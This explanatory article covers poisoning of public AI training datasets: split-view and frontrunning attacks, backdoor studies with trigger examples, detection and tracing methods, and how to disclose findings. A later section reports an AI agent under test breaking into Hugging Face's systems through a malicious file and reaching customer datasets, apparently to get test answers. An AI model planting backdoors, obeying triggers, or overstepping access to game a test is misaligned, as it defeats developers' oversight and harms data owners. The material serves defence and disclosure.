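# Disclosure and remediation of poisoned public datasets used to train AI systems

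## How public training datasets are published and how they are poisoned

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. A dataset that contains such data is poisoned, even if nobody has trained a model on it yet. AI models learn from examples, often billions of them, and many come from public datasets that researchers and companies collect from the open web and let anyone reuse. Nobody reads these datasets in full. Strangers wrote most of the pages in them, and for some datasets, strangers can still change what a user receives years after release.

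Attackers usually aim to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase or pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. It then does something the attacker chose, such as producing nonsense or complying with a request it would otherwise refuse. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so they tend to miss the backdoor. Some attacks need no trigger and make a model misclassify one chosen image or favour one brand over its rival.

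Cleaning up after an attack depends a good deal on how the dataset reached the public, because the form of publication settles who can change the data after release and who can put it right. Five parties have a hand in this, though one person may play several of the roles:

- The website owner controls a page or picture that the dataset copies or points to.
- The maintainer publishes the dataset and can change it.
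- The host stores the dataset's files. Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets, is a well-known one.
- The downloader fetches a copy, usually with software that somebody else wrote.
- The model developer trains a model on that copy.

Most of these people never deal with one another. A website owner may not know that a picture on the site is in a dataset.

### Three forms of publication

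An index dataset is a published list of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the content separately. LAION-5B, for instance, lists about five billion image addresses with their captions; the images would fill several hundred terabytes. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) say that maintainers publish addresses instead of images because of storage cost, privacy and copyright.

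The pictures behind the list can change even if the list stays the same for a decade. Whoever controls a web address decides what the next downloader gets. This may be the original website owner, an intruder on the website, or a stranger who bought the domain name after the owner let it expire. Whoever it is cannot change the captions, which are stored in the maintainer's file. The maintainer cannot restore the old picture on somebody else's website, but can remove the entry from the list or publish a fingerprint of the original so that downloaders can reject a replacement. Neither step changes the copies that people already have.

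A snapshot dataset is a stored copy of web content from a set time. Examples include Wikipedia's regular dumps, which are downloadable copies of the whole encyclopedia, and the releases of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that crawls the web and gives the results away. Outsiders cannot alter a snapshot once it is published, but they can poison it by changing a live page before the page is copied. Removing the bad passage from the live page afterwards does not change the snapshot, and only the snapshot's publisher can issue a corrected one.

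Snapshots also feed other datasets, so a fault in one can spread to them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open text corpus for training language models, and 100% of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open corpora.

Other maintainers upload complete files to a host. Website owners then no longer control the data. Anyone with write access to the maintainer's account can change the files, including someone who has stolen the password, and the host can remove them. This form is the easiest to repair if the maintainer is honest, because the maintainer can upload a corrected version at any time. *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes an adversary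 who publishes either a new poisoned dataset or a poisoned variant of an existing open one. In that case the host has to act, because the maintainer is the attacker.

These forms overlap. The list that makes up an index dataset is itself a file on some host, and FineWeb is a filtered copy of Common Crawl's snapshots, published as files. One bad web page may therefore be in three places, with a different person able to remove it from each.

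### Split-view poisoning

Split-view poisoning means changing the content at an address listed in an index dataset after the maintainer has collected that content. Anyone who later downloads from the same list receives different content from what the maintainer saw.

An attacker could replace the images a dataset links to by breaking into the websites that host them. Carlini and colleagues studied a method that needs no break-in. Owners often let domain names expire, and anyone can then register the name and serve different images at the old addresses. In 2022 the team looked up every domain in ten popular datasets. In LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million images, 0.71% of the data was hosted on expired domains. The figure was 1.51% for COYO-700M, a list of about 747 million images, and 6.48% for PubFig, a face dataset from 2010. Older datasets generally had a larger share of their data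 on expired domains.

Some expired domains are not for sale at a reasonable price. Even so, at 2023 prices, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, and researchers found that same day that 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the list, and some of the domains they collected first had lapsed before the release.

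This attack works only if people still download the images from their original web addresses. To find out whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, answered every request with a "not found" message and studied the logs. Using fairly strict criteria, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

Researchers tested whether poisoning a very small share of a dataset would affect a model trained on it. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, with poisoned ones and kept the original captions. The domains that hosted the original images were on sale for $1,000 in total. The image model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. Attacks meant to get a picture classified as unsafe content succeeded more than 90% of the time.

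The measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and domain prices and download habits may have changed since. They show that the attack was cheap and feasible. The team also looked for signs that anyone had carried it out and found none.

### Frontrunning poisoning

Frontrunning poisoning means making a short-lived edit just before a snapshot, so that the snapshot keeps it. Carlini and colleagues analyzed this attack on Wikipedia. Volunteers there undo much of the vandalism within minutes, so a vandal who edits at random times will usually miss the snapshot. But the snapshot process copied articles regularly enough that an outsider could predict roughly when it would reach a given page.

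Such an edit fails if it comes after the page has been copied, or so early that an editor reverts it before the page is copied. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history that a well-timed edit would avoid both problems in an average of 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calls its estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia conservative, because it uses the pessimistic end of its timing intervals and allows only one attempt per article. However, the estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive addresses, which the paper acknowledges would probably keep anyone from reaching 6.5% in practice. The figure is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia that one person could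 poison. That chance was often higher for smaller communities. Of the non-English Wikipedias analyzed, 63% were easier to poison than the English one, the median was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

The effect of a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot depends on how much of a model's training data comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia made up over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model from Google. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so even a small fraction of them is a lot of pages.

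Graf and colleagues went on to ask about the rest of the web, where an attacker could post text in the public comments under other people's pages. That needs neither an expired domain nor any timing, but it is much less certain to work, because the text has to survive everything that happens between a web page and a finished corpus. They split the problem into three steps and multiplied the chances:

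- 3.4% of sampled Common Crawl pages carried comments.
- Where there were comments, 71.9% of the inserted text survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- Of those pages, 5.5% passed the filters that Dolma 3's makers use to discard poor material.

The product is about 0.13% (the paper's introduction has 0.15%), or twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The team simulated all of this on stored pages and posted nothing to real sites. The comparison with Wikipedia assumes an attacker who tries every page in the crawl, which nobody could do without being noticed. The simulation does show that text from strangers can get through ordinary filtering. The team also tried advertisements, but these did not get through because the text extracted from the crawler's output does not include the ad's wording.

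### Why small amounts matter

Models can learn well despite a surprising amount of random error in their training data, because scattered mistakes don't consistently teach the model any one wrong behavior. Poisoned examples all teach the same behavior, so a seemingly negligible share of them can be enough to change what the model does.

It was less clear how small a share would suffice. Researchers had mostly stated the attacker's task as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models, trained on more text, would need proportionally more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; the UK government's AI Security Institute; and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science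 and AI.

The team trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They ran every setting three times.

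The researchers planted a narrow behaviour in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured it by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is, and judged that a rise of 50 after the trigger already means visibly broken output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, while the attack did not work at any size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, a roughly twentyfold difference that hardly changed the outcome.

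So a maintainer cannot dismiss a report of poisoning just because the affected share is tiny. But people who quote the 250 figure often leave out the study's limits. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their material into a training set.

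Harder behaviours seem to take more poisoned documents to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make them run an attacker's code. With 250 poisoned documents, the behaviour never appeared in any of five settings, each run once. They then raised the poison to 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or around half a million documents by the paper's conversion rate. In the strongest case, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, and it succeeded on 50.9% of single tries. Later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed it.

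It is hard to tell whether this behaviour also depends on a fixed number of poisoned documents. With one kind of trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave final success rates (again counting any success in 32 tries) of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% at three model sizes. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the spread.

The evidence is clearer for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in agents that call software tools, reports that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No backdoor took hold with up to 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 made up 49% of the data, but success became common from about 1,000.

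The effects of poisoning can also fade during later training. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, again at 0.1% of the training text, and the raw models showed it clearly at every size. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, their two largest models kept less than 15% of the effect. Those models had 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with size, as their backdoor was strongest in their largest model after all the later training. The two teams planted very different behaviours by different means, and nobody has yet worked out which result is the better guide to poison in general. The figure of 250 is a poor safety threshold in either direction, since it was enough for gibberish but far too low for the agents.

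### What a cryptographic hash does

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. For a file that holds only the word "hello", the string begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, it begins 185f8db3. The two fingerprints have no visible relation, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint as an existing one.

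A maintainer can counter split-view poisoning fairly directly by recording a hash of each picture when collecting it. A downloader can then hash each picture received and discard any that don't match. The hash has to be of the picture itself. Carlini and colleagues note that one release of LAION-5B had hashes of the text of each address and caption, but swapping the picture changes neither.

A hash mismatch proves that a file has changed, but not why. Websites resize and re-encode images for ordinary reasons. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images, and in 2023 they downloaded the images again from the same addresses. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Anyone who kept only matching files would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably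 changed in harmless ways.

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint meant to stay the same when someone has only resized or re-encoded an image, so checking images against it discards far less data than requiring an exact match. However, an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so the check is a weak defence against deliberate tampering.

A matching hash shows that a file is the one the maintainer hashed, but not that the file was clean at that point. Frontrunning poisoning happens before the maintainer computes the hash, so a poisoned Wikipedia dump will match its hash for everyone who downloads it.

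### Faults that are not poisoning

Plenty else can be wrong with a public dataset, and much of it needs different handling.

Accidental errors, such as a wrong label or a garbled page, involve no attacker, and the maintainer can usually correct them openly in the next version. Unlawful content is harmful even if no model is trained on it, and the person who finds it may not be allowed to keep a copy or pass one on as evidence. Leaked secrets are passwords and access keys that somebody exposed on a web page and a crawler then copied. Their owners have to replace them, because deleting them from the dataset does not make them safe again.

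A malicious dataset file attacks the computer that opens it, for example by running hidden code when a program loads the data. People sometimes confusingly call this poisoning too, but the damage happens on loading and is unrelated to what a model learns. Ordinary software security practices apply to such files. A poisoned file can be safe to open, with nothing in it for a virus scanner to detect.

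Poisoning differs from an accident in its intent, which is often the last thing anyone can establish. Someone who finds a new picture at an old web address can immediately see that it has changed. It takes much more work to find out whether the domain's new owner wanted to influence a model or just run advertisements.

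## Finding poisoned or altered data

Investigators can often establish that somebody changed a dataset, even if they never learn why. The most reliable method is to compare the data with a trusted copy of the original. Without one, they have to look for records that seem out of place, which works much less well. If they already have a misbehaving model, they can also work backwards from it to the data.

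### Comparing with a known good copy

To find every change, an investigator hashes each file in the suspect copy and in a copy saved before the suspected attack, then lists the files that differ. If the maintainer published hashes of the content when first collecting it, the investigator can use those instead of the old copy.

Published hashes help only if people check them. The old face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub both come with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each, they found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. The PubFig one left this to a separate script the user had to run. Many people who hold these datasets have probably never checked their copies.

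A mismatch can have an innocent cause, so the next step is to check whether the domain has changed owner. Whois, a public lookup service for domain registrations, usually gives the date of the last purchase. If the images on a domain have changed and somebody bought the domain after the dataset's release, that fits a split-view attack. This test only catches attackers who buy domains. It misses those who break into a website or post text in the comments on somebody else's page.

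A snapshot such as a Wikipedia dump has no "clean" version to compare it with, but Wikipedia publishes a complete, timestamped list of edits, so an investigator can look for edits that got into the dump and that volunteers undid soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues identified reversions by searching editors' comments for stock phrases, which would also work here. They found that on English Wikipedia about half of reversions come within five minutes and 90% within a day, so checking a dump against the encyclopedia a day later should expose most of the vandalism that volunteers ever catch. It won't expose subtle edits that everyone mistakes for good ones.

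Poisoned data is even harder to find in Common Crawl, which has no trusted earlier copy and no editors, and whose web pages can legitimately change beyond recognition between two crawls. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. They left the details to future work.

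### The search for real split-view attacks

Carlini and colleagues used the two-part test, changed images plus a changed owner, to look for past attacks. They began with Conceptual Captions, also called CC3M, because they had its original images. For every domain that hosted more than ten of these images, they used software to measure how similar the old and new pictures looked.

One domain fit the pattern. A domain squatter, someone who buys lapsed names to resell them or earn money from visitors, had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement. Comparing exact hashes turned up two more domains, but both were false alarms. The original owners still had them, but their entries in the internet's address system had temporarily lapsed and the websites had re-encoded their images.

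Anyone who downloaded CC3M without checking hashes would have received an advertisement from the squatter's domain, paired with the caption of a photograph that was no longer there. That is bad training data, and it arrived by the same route a poisoner would use, but there is no sign that the squatter was thinking about AI models.

LAION-400M was harder to search because nobody had saved the original image files. The team had only an embedding of each image from the November 2021 release. An embedding is a list of numbers that an image model computes to represent what a picture shows. The team compared these embeddings with those of the images it downloaded in April and August 2022. It counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings was below 0.99, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

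By that measure, 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August, which is well over 40% of the dataset. About three quarters of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. None of the domains matched the two-part pattern. The team also sampled a few thousand of them, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that looked malicious. Many still belonged to their original owners, and others were up for sale or had redacted records.

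The search found no confirmed attack on either dataset. This is decent evidence that CC3M was not attacked, since the researchers had the original images, but weaker evidence for LAION-400M. Embeddings can miss a poisoned image built to resemble the original, and a redacted registration can hide a domain's sale. The search of LAION-400M also stops in August 2022, so it would miss any domain bought later.

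### Searching without a good copy

Most poisoning relies on repetition, because a model needs many examples of a pattern to learn it. Investigators can look for this repetition even without an earlier version of the data for comparison.

The easiest search is for a known trigger string, taken from a published attack or an earlier report. Searching a large dataset for an exact phrase is routine, and a match is easy to show to others. If no string is known, the investigator can look for repeated templates, such as long identical passages on unrelated websites. Most matches will be cookie notices and licence texts, so someone has to review them.

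A third approach looks for unusual clusters. In activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, the investigator trains a model on the suspect data and records the activity in one of its last layers for every example with a given label. The model recognises poisoned examples by their trigger and clean ones by their content, so the poisoned examples tend to form a small, separate cluster. The method is hard to apply to a raw web crawl because it was designed for labelled data and requires a trained model. *SAGE* (2026) cleans data by similarity to already verified examples and doesn't require a full trusted copy.

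All these methods depend on poison looking different from the data around it, and an attacker can try to make it blend in. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 100 poisoned and 5,040 harmless mathematics examples. Three of the filters were anomaly detectors, which score how unusual a text is, and the researchers set them to flag the most unusual 2%. They also had a language model judge each example's quality. Most settings caught no poisoned examples. The best one missed most of the poison and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison with no false alarms.

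The filters failed because the poisoned examples were ordinary, well-written exchanges on the right subject. The test was easier than real conditions in one respect, because about one example in fifty was poisoned. In a web-scale dataset the share would be thousands of times smaller.

The automatic selection that many image datasets go through doesn't reliably keep out poisoned data. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) examines three such pipelines, including the one behind LAION. They are designed to reduce noise and the need for human labels, but the study argues that they remain open to poisoning because they take in so much unvetted material.

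Even judging each record perfectly might not be enough, because whether a backdoor forms can also depend on the clean records. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples and found that a backdoor sometimes failed to form. When they mixed the same examples with clean ones that shared the task and format, the backdoor became reliable. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous, since the trigger always appears with the bad behaviour but so do many other features. The clean examples share those other features but lack the trigger, so adding them ties the bad behaviour to the trigger.

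Suspect records need to be tested together with the ordinary data they came with. If a small model trained only on the suspect records behaves normally, the records could still be harmful.

String searches can also miss poisoned data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made language models learn secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training text. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough. They propose this as a way for dataset owners to prove that somebody trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same method, and a search of the dataset would find no trigger string.

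In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text never mentions the trait. They report that a defender who knows exactly how the poison was placed still can't filter it out. It survived 11 defences that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They recommend that defenders also examine the inside of the model and audit it after training.

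These are laboratory attacks by people who know the defences well. A less careful attacker may leave a trigger that is easy to find, so it makes sense to start with the searches that take the least work. But finding nothing only rules out the crude kinds of poison, and a maintainer shouldn't announce on that basis that a dataset is clean.

### Working back from a misbehaving model

Sometimes the first sign of poisoned or altered data is a model behaving strangely. An investigator who also has the training data can then try to find which records caused the behaviour.

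*Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) describes an early method for tracing an attack back to the poisoned training data, starting from one known bad output. The method groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, makes the model approximately "unlearn" one group, and checks whether the attack still works. If it does, that group is benign and drops out of the search. Repeating this leaves a small set of records on which the attack depends.

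*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) addresses the same problem in code-completion models. Its tool, CodeTracer, starts from a malicious suggestion and identifies the fine-tuning examples most likely to have caused it. The paper argues that earlier tracing methods, including Shan's, don't work well in this setting. Clustering fails because attackers write the backdoored code to look harmless, and some newer methods classify a whole pool of candidates without identifying the individual records a maintainer would need to remove.

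CodeTracer works on fine-tuning data, which is usually much smaller than a pretraining corpus. Its success there does not guarantee that tracing one bad output through billions of web documents would be affordable.

Tracing also requires that someone has seen the bad output. With a backdoor, a tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess it or come across it by chance. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model normally corrects a user's wrong guess at a capital city, but agrees with it if the question opens with "Quartz ledger:".

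Researchers are working on ways to recover triggers from the model itself. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for doing so when the training data is unavailable, perhaps because the attacker has deleted it. Such tests on trained models matter here mainly because an investigator can search a dataset for a recovered trigger. That takes much less work than looking for odd records, at least if the attacker put the trigger phrase in the data.

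### Whether anyone has confirmed a real case

Carlini and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had poisoned a web-scale dataset in the real world. Confirmed cases since then are hard to find, but that is far from proof that there have been none. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, calls such attacks "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical", citing researchers' demonstrations as evidence. Graf and colleagues simulated their comment attack.

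There is better evidence of attempts to poison training data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* summarises a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that described a coordinated attempt by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Follow-up research by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that popular chatbots cite the network's websites. But a chatbot can cite a page found through a web search, so a citation doesn't show that the page was in any training dataset, let alone which one.

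Some artists use a tool called Nightshade, which alters pictures in ways people barely notice so that models learn badly from them. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes these artists as part of a wider movement that hopes to spoil future models with misleading material, and notes that companies' filtering makes this harder. A dataset counts as poisoned if a crawler has collected any of these pictures for it, which has quite likely happened somewhere. However, that likelihood is much weaker evidence than a verified attack on a named dataset with identified records.

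Current detection methods could easily miss a competent attack on a large text dataset, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened.

### Why most alerts are false

When poison is rare, even a good detector can flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. Suppose a dataset of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A detector catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. That catch rate would be far higher than any filter achieved in the crowdsourced fine-tuning test.

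The detector finds 225 of the 250 poisoned documents, but it also flags 0.1% of nearly a billion clean ones, or about a million. Roughly one alert in 4,400 is therefore real. Reviewing every alert at one minute each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Checking a random sample doesn't help much, since 1,000 alerts would probably include no poisoned documents, and the investigator might conclude that the detector was broken or the dataset clean.

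For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one clean document in 4.4 million. A filter that flags odd-looking text is unlikely to achieve that rate, because many clean documents on the web look odd.

A better approach is to add a second test that fails for different reasons. If two detectors with these error rates made their mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would leave about 200 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, which a small team could review in a few days. Real detectors are seldom independent, because a page that one language model flags as unusual is usually flagged by another. Checking domain ownership is useful because the result doesn't depend on how an image looks. In CC3M, well over a million images no longer matched their hashes, but only three domains remained after the researchers added the ownership test and excluded domains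 with few images.

Reviewing alerts in groups also helps. A peculiar phrase in one document is little reason for suspicion, but the same phrase in 200 flagged documents on unrelated websites is worth a few hours of investigation. This works for attacks that repeat a trigger, but an attacker may evade it by varying the wording.

### Scanning a whole platform

Very large searches are feasible when each finding can be checked automatically. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked passwords and access keys, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a total of 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (2026), Ayrey reports that the company found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

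These were leaked secrets, and nothing suggests that anyone planted them to influence a model, but the search method is relevant. Many access keys have a recognisable format, so a program can pick out candidates and then test each one with the service that issued it. Of 6,802 database logins of one type, for example, 6,121 still connected. This test removes the base-rate problem because it eliminates nearly all the false alarms without human review.

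No service can confirm that a sentence is poisoned, so a search for poison has no such second step. But if investigators learn a particular trigger string, they could search the platform for it in much the same way, and the scan suggests that one company can search that much data. The scan also found one live key in about 18 copies of the same leaked conversation, so a platform-wide search can help locate copies of a known bad record.

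The figures come from a vendor with a product to sell, and there is no independent count to compare them with. The article's date is also wrong. It says 1 June 2026, but the text mentions the Hugging Face breach, which happened in July. Ayrey says the scan began before news of the breach broke and that Hugging Face saw the results before publication. Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, contributed code to the scanner, which makes it unlikely that the figures were entirely invented but doesn't verify the count.

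### Checking datasets after the Hugging Face breach

A break-in at a host puts the integrity of everything stored there in doubt. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. It got in through a malicious dataset file that made one of Hugging Face's machines run the agent's code.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models or datasets, but said the company's software packages were "verified clean". The second claim is stronger because it means that somebody checked the packages and they passed, whereas a lack of evidence may only mean that nothing turned up in the logs. The statement doesn't explain how the company checked the datasets.

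Hugging Face's later timeline is more specific. It says that the agent accessed five customer datasets, apparently in search of answers to the test it was taking, and that no other public datasets were affected, according to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The reconstruction covers about 17,600 recovered actions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the affair, points out that such findings are limited to what the company examined. For instance, the absence of database writes from the machines it examined doesn't show what happened elsewhere.

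There is no particular reason to suspect tampering. The agent seems to have wanted the test solutions, and altering other people's training data wouldn't have helped it. But proving that the data wasn't altered would take more than the company has described. The best evidence would be a list of hashes for every public dataset file, made before 9 July and stored somewhere the intruder couldn't write to. Hugging Face, or preferably an outsider, could hash the current files and compare the results with that list. Maintainers could then confirm whether they had made each change.

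Individual users can do a smaller version of this today. Anyone who kept an earlier download of a dataset can compare it with the current files, and a maintainer can compare the public files with the originals on their own machine. These checks don't depend on the host's logs, which an intruder with enough access might have altered.

As a more permanent arrangement, Carlini and colleagues propose that maintainers publish what they distribute in a public log, modelled on the logs browsers use to spot fraudulent website certificates. This would prevent a compromised maintainer or host from secretly giving different data to different people.

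### What to have in hand before reporting

A detector's score isn't enough to justify a report, given how many false alerts a detector produces. A maintainer who receives a few reports of that kind will reasonably stop reading them. At a minimum, the finder should have:

- the name and version of the dataset, the hash of the file, and the record numbers or web addresses concerned;
- the old and new content, or their hashes, with the dates of both downloads. If there is no old copy, the finder needs the pattern that the suspect records share and a count of how often it occurs in similar data that nobody suspects;
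- a second download of the same records, preferably by someone else on another network, because a website can fail temporarily or send different visitors different content;
- the innocent explanations already considered, such as re-encoding, a lapsed registration or a squatter's advertisement, with the reason each one doesn't fit;
- the number of records searched as well as the number found.

The finder doesn't have to prove intent or show that any model has learned the bad behaviour before reporting the problem. Either could take months, and people would keep downloading the data. But the report should call the records "altered" or "suspicious" until evidence suggests intent, such as the same trigger phrase in records from unrelated websites.

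## Reporting a poisoned dataset

A finder with good evidence still has to report it to someone who can act on it. For software, this is usually the company that wrote the program, which can issue a fix. With a public dataset, the maintainer may have changed jobs, the host may never have looked at the contents, and there may be no list of users.

Security researchers report software vulnerabilities through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those who can fix the problem and publishes after an agreed time. Most of this procedure also works for datasets, though finding out who can fix what takes more work.

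### Whom to tell

Someone who finds poisoned data should usually tell the maintainer first, in private. Maintainers can correct the official version, and because they know how they collected the data, they may spot an innocent explanation that the finder missed. If the maintainer doesn't reply within about a week, the finder should contact the host, which can put up a warning or disable the files. If people are downloading harmful records, it makes sense to write to both on the same day.

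If the maintainer may be the attacker, the finder should tell the host before the maintainer. An intruder may also have taken over the maintainer's account, and a message sent through it would then only warn the intruder. The finder should look for another address for the maintainer, such as one on a university staff page.

If a dataset copies or points to web pages, the finder can report the poisoning to the website owners. An owner whose site an attacker broke into or filled with comments is a victim and can remove the material, which protects later downloads and crawls. If the domain has changed hands, the new owner may be the attacker, who could put the original pictures back within minutes of being contacted, so the finder should save the evidence before writing. Former owners are unlikely to be much help. Carlini and colleagues put a notice on the expired domains they bought, with an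 email address and an offer to return any domain that had lapsed by accident, but nobody wrote to them.

The next people to notify are the large users, meaning developers known to have trained on the dataset and people who have built other datasets from it. The second group is easy to forget. Carlini's team found that people rarely downloaded the billion-image LAION lists whole, because they mostly used them as a source for smaller collections such as LAION-Aesthetics. Someone using one of those collections may never look at the parent dataset's page. But each extra person told in private makes a leak more likely, so starting with those who are about to train a model is sensible.

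A coordinator is an organisation that passes reports between finders and the affected parties and keeps them to a timetable. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It is worth involving when many parties need the same information, when the maintainer refuses to engage, or when the finder wants to stay anonymous. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that CERT/CC's was one of only three that accepted anonymous reports. CERT/CC's form covers vulnerabilities in any company's systems, but its staff mostly deal with software, so a report about a dataset will probably get further if it opens by naming the models or products that use the data.

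### If the maintainer has gone

Datasets often stay in use after the projects that made them have ended. In 2022 and 2023, Carlini's team still counted at least 15 downloads a month of PubFig, a collection of face images from 2010, and at least three a month of VGG Face, another from 2015.

The contact address on an old paper often belongs to a student who has since left, so the senior author or the department is more likely to be reachable. The finder should set a deadline, perhaps two weeks, and keep a record of each attempt. After that, the host decides whether to take the files offline. If the files are on a university's own server, the university is the host, and its computer security team can take them down.

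A host can stop distributing a file or attach a warning, but it rarely knows the data well enough to repair it. Someone else may be able to do part of the maintainer's job. Carlini and colleagues point out that any trusted third party can publish hashes of the original images, and they did so for the datasets where they had original or nearly original data. Most finders won't have the clean early copy this requires, but they can still publish a list of the records they believe are bad.

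### What the report should contain

When Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, people who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce a problem and decide how urgent it was. The researchers compared forms that ranged from seven to 53 fields. Someone reporting a poisoned dataset can satisfy both groups by writing a message that a busy volunteer can read in a minute and attaching the evidence.

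The table shows a report on an invented dataset, a list of two million bird photographs. Someone has bought a lapsed domain and replaced its hawk pictures with pictures of sparrows, each with a yellow square in one corner. The new pictures are still captioned "hawk".

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset and version | Garden Birds 2M, version 1.2, with the hash of the list file |
| Records | 412 entries, all on one domain; record numbers and addresses attached |
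| Hashes | One for each original picture and one for its replacement |
| Dates | Originals last seen 14 February 2026; replacements first seen 9 March and last seen 2 June |
| Suspected effect | A model may label any bird as a hawk if the picture has a yellow square; nobody has tested this |
| How to reproduce | Download the 412 addresses, compare the hashes, and look up when the domain last changed hands |
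| Known copies | One university mirror, and one smaller dataset that uses 190 of the entries |
| Who knows, and publication plans | Maintainer and host told on 3 June; finder proposes to publish a warning on 17 June |

The dates let other users work out whether their copies are affected. Anyone who downloaded Garden Birds before 14 February has the original pictures, and anyone who downloaded it between 9 March and 2 June probably has the sparrows. Those who downloaded it between 14 February and 9 March have to check the files themselves. Users can't work out which group they are in from a report that gives only the day of discovery. For a snapshot dataset, the important date is when the crawler copied the page, which may be weeks before the snapshot's release.

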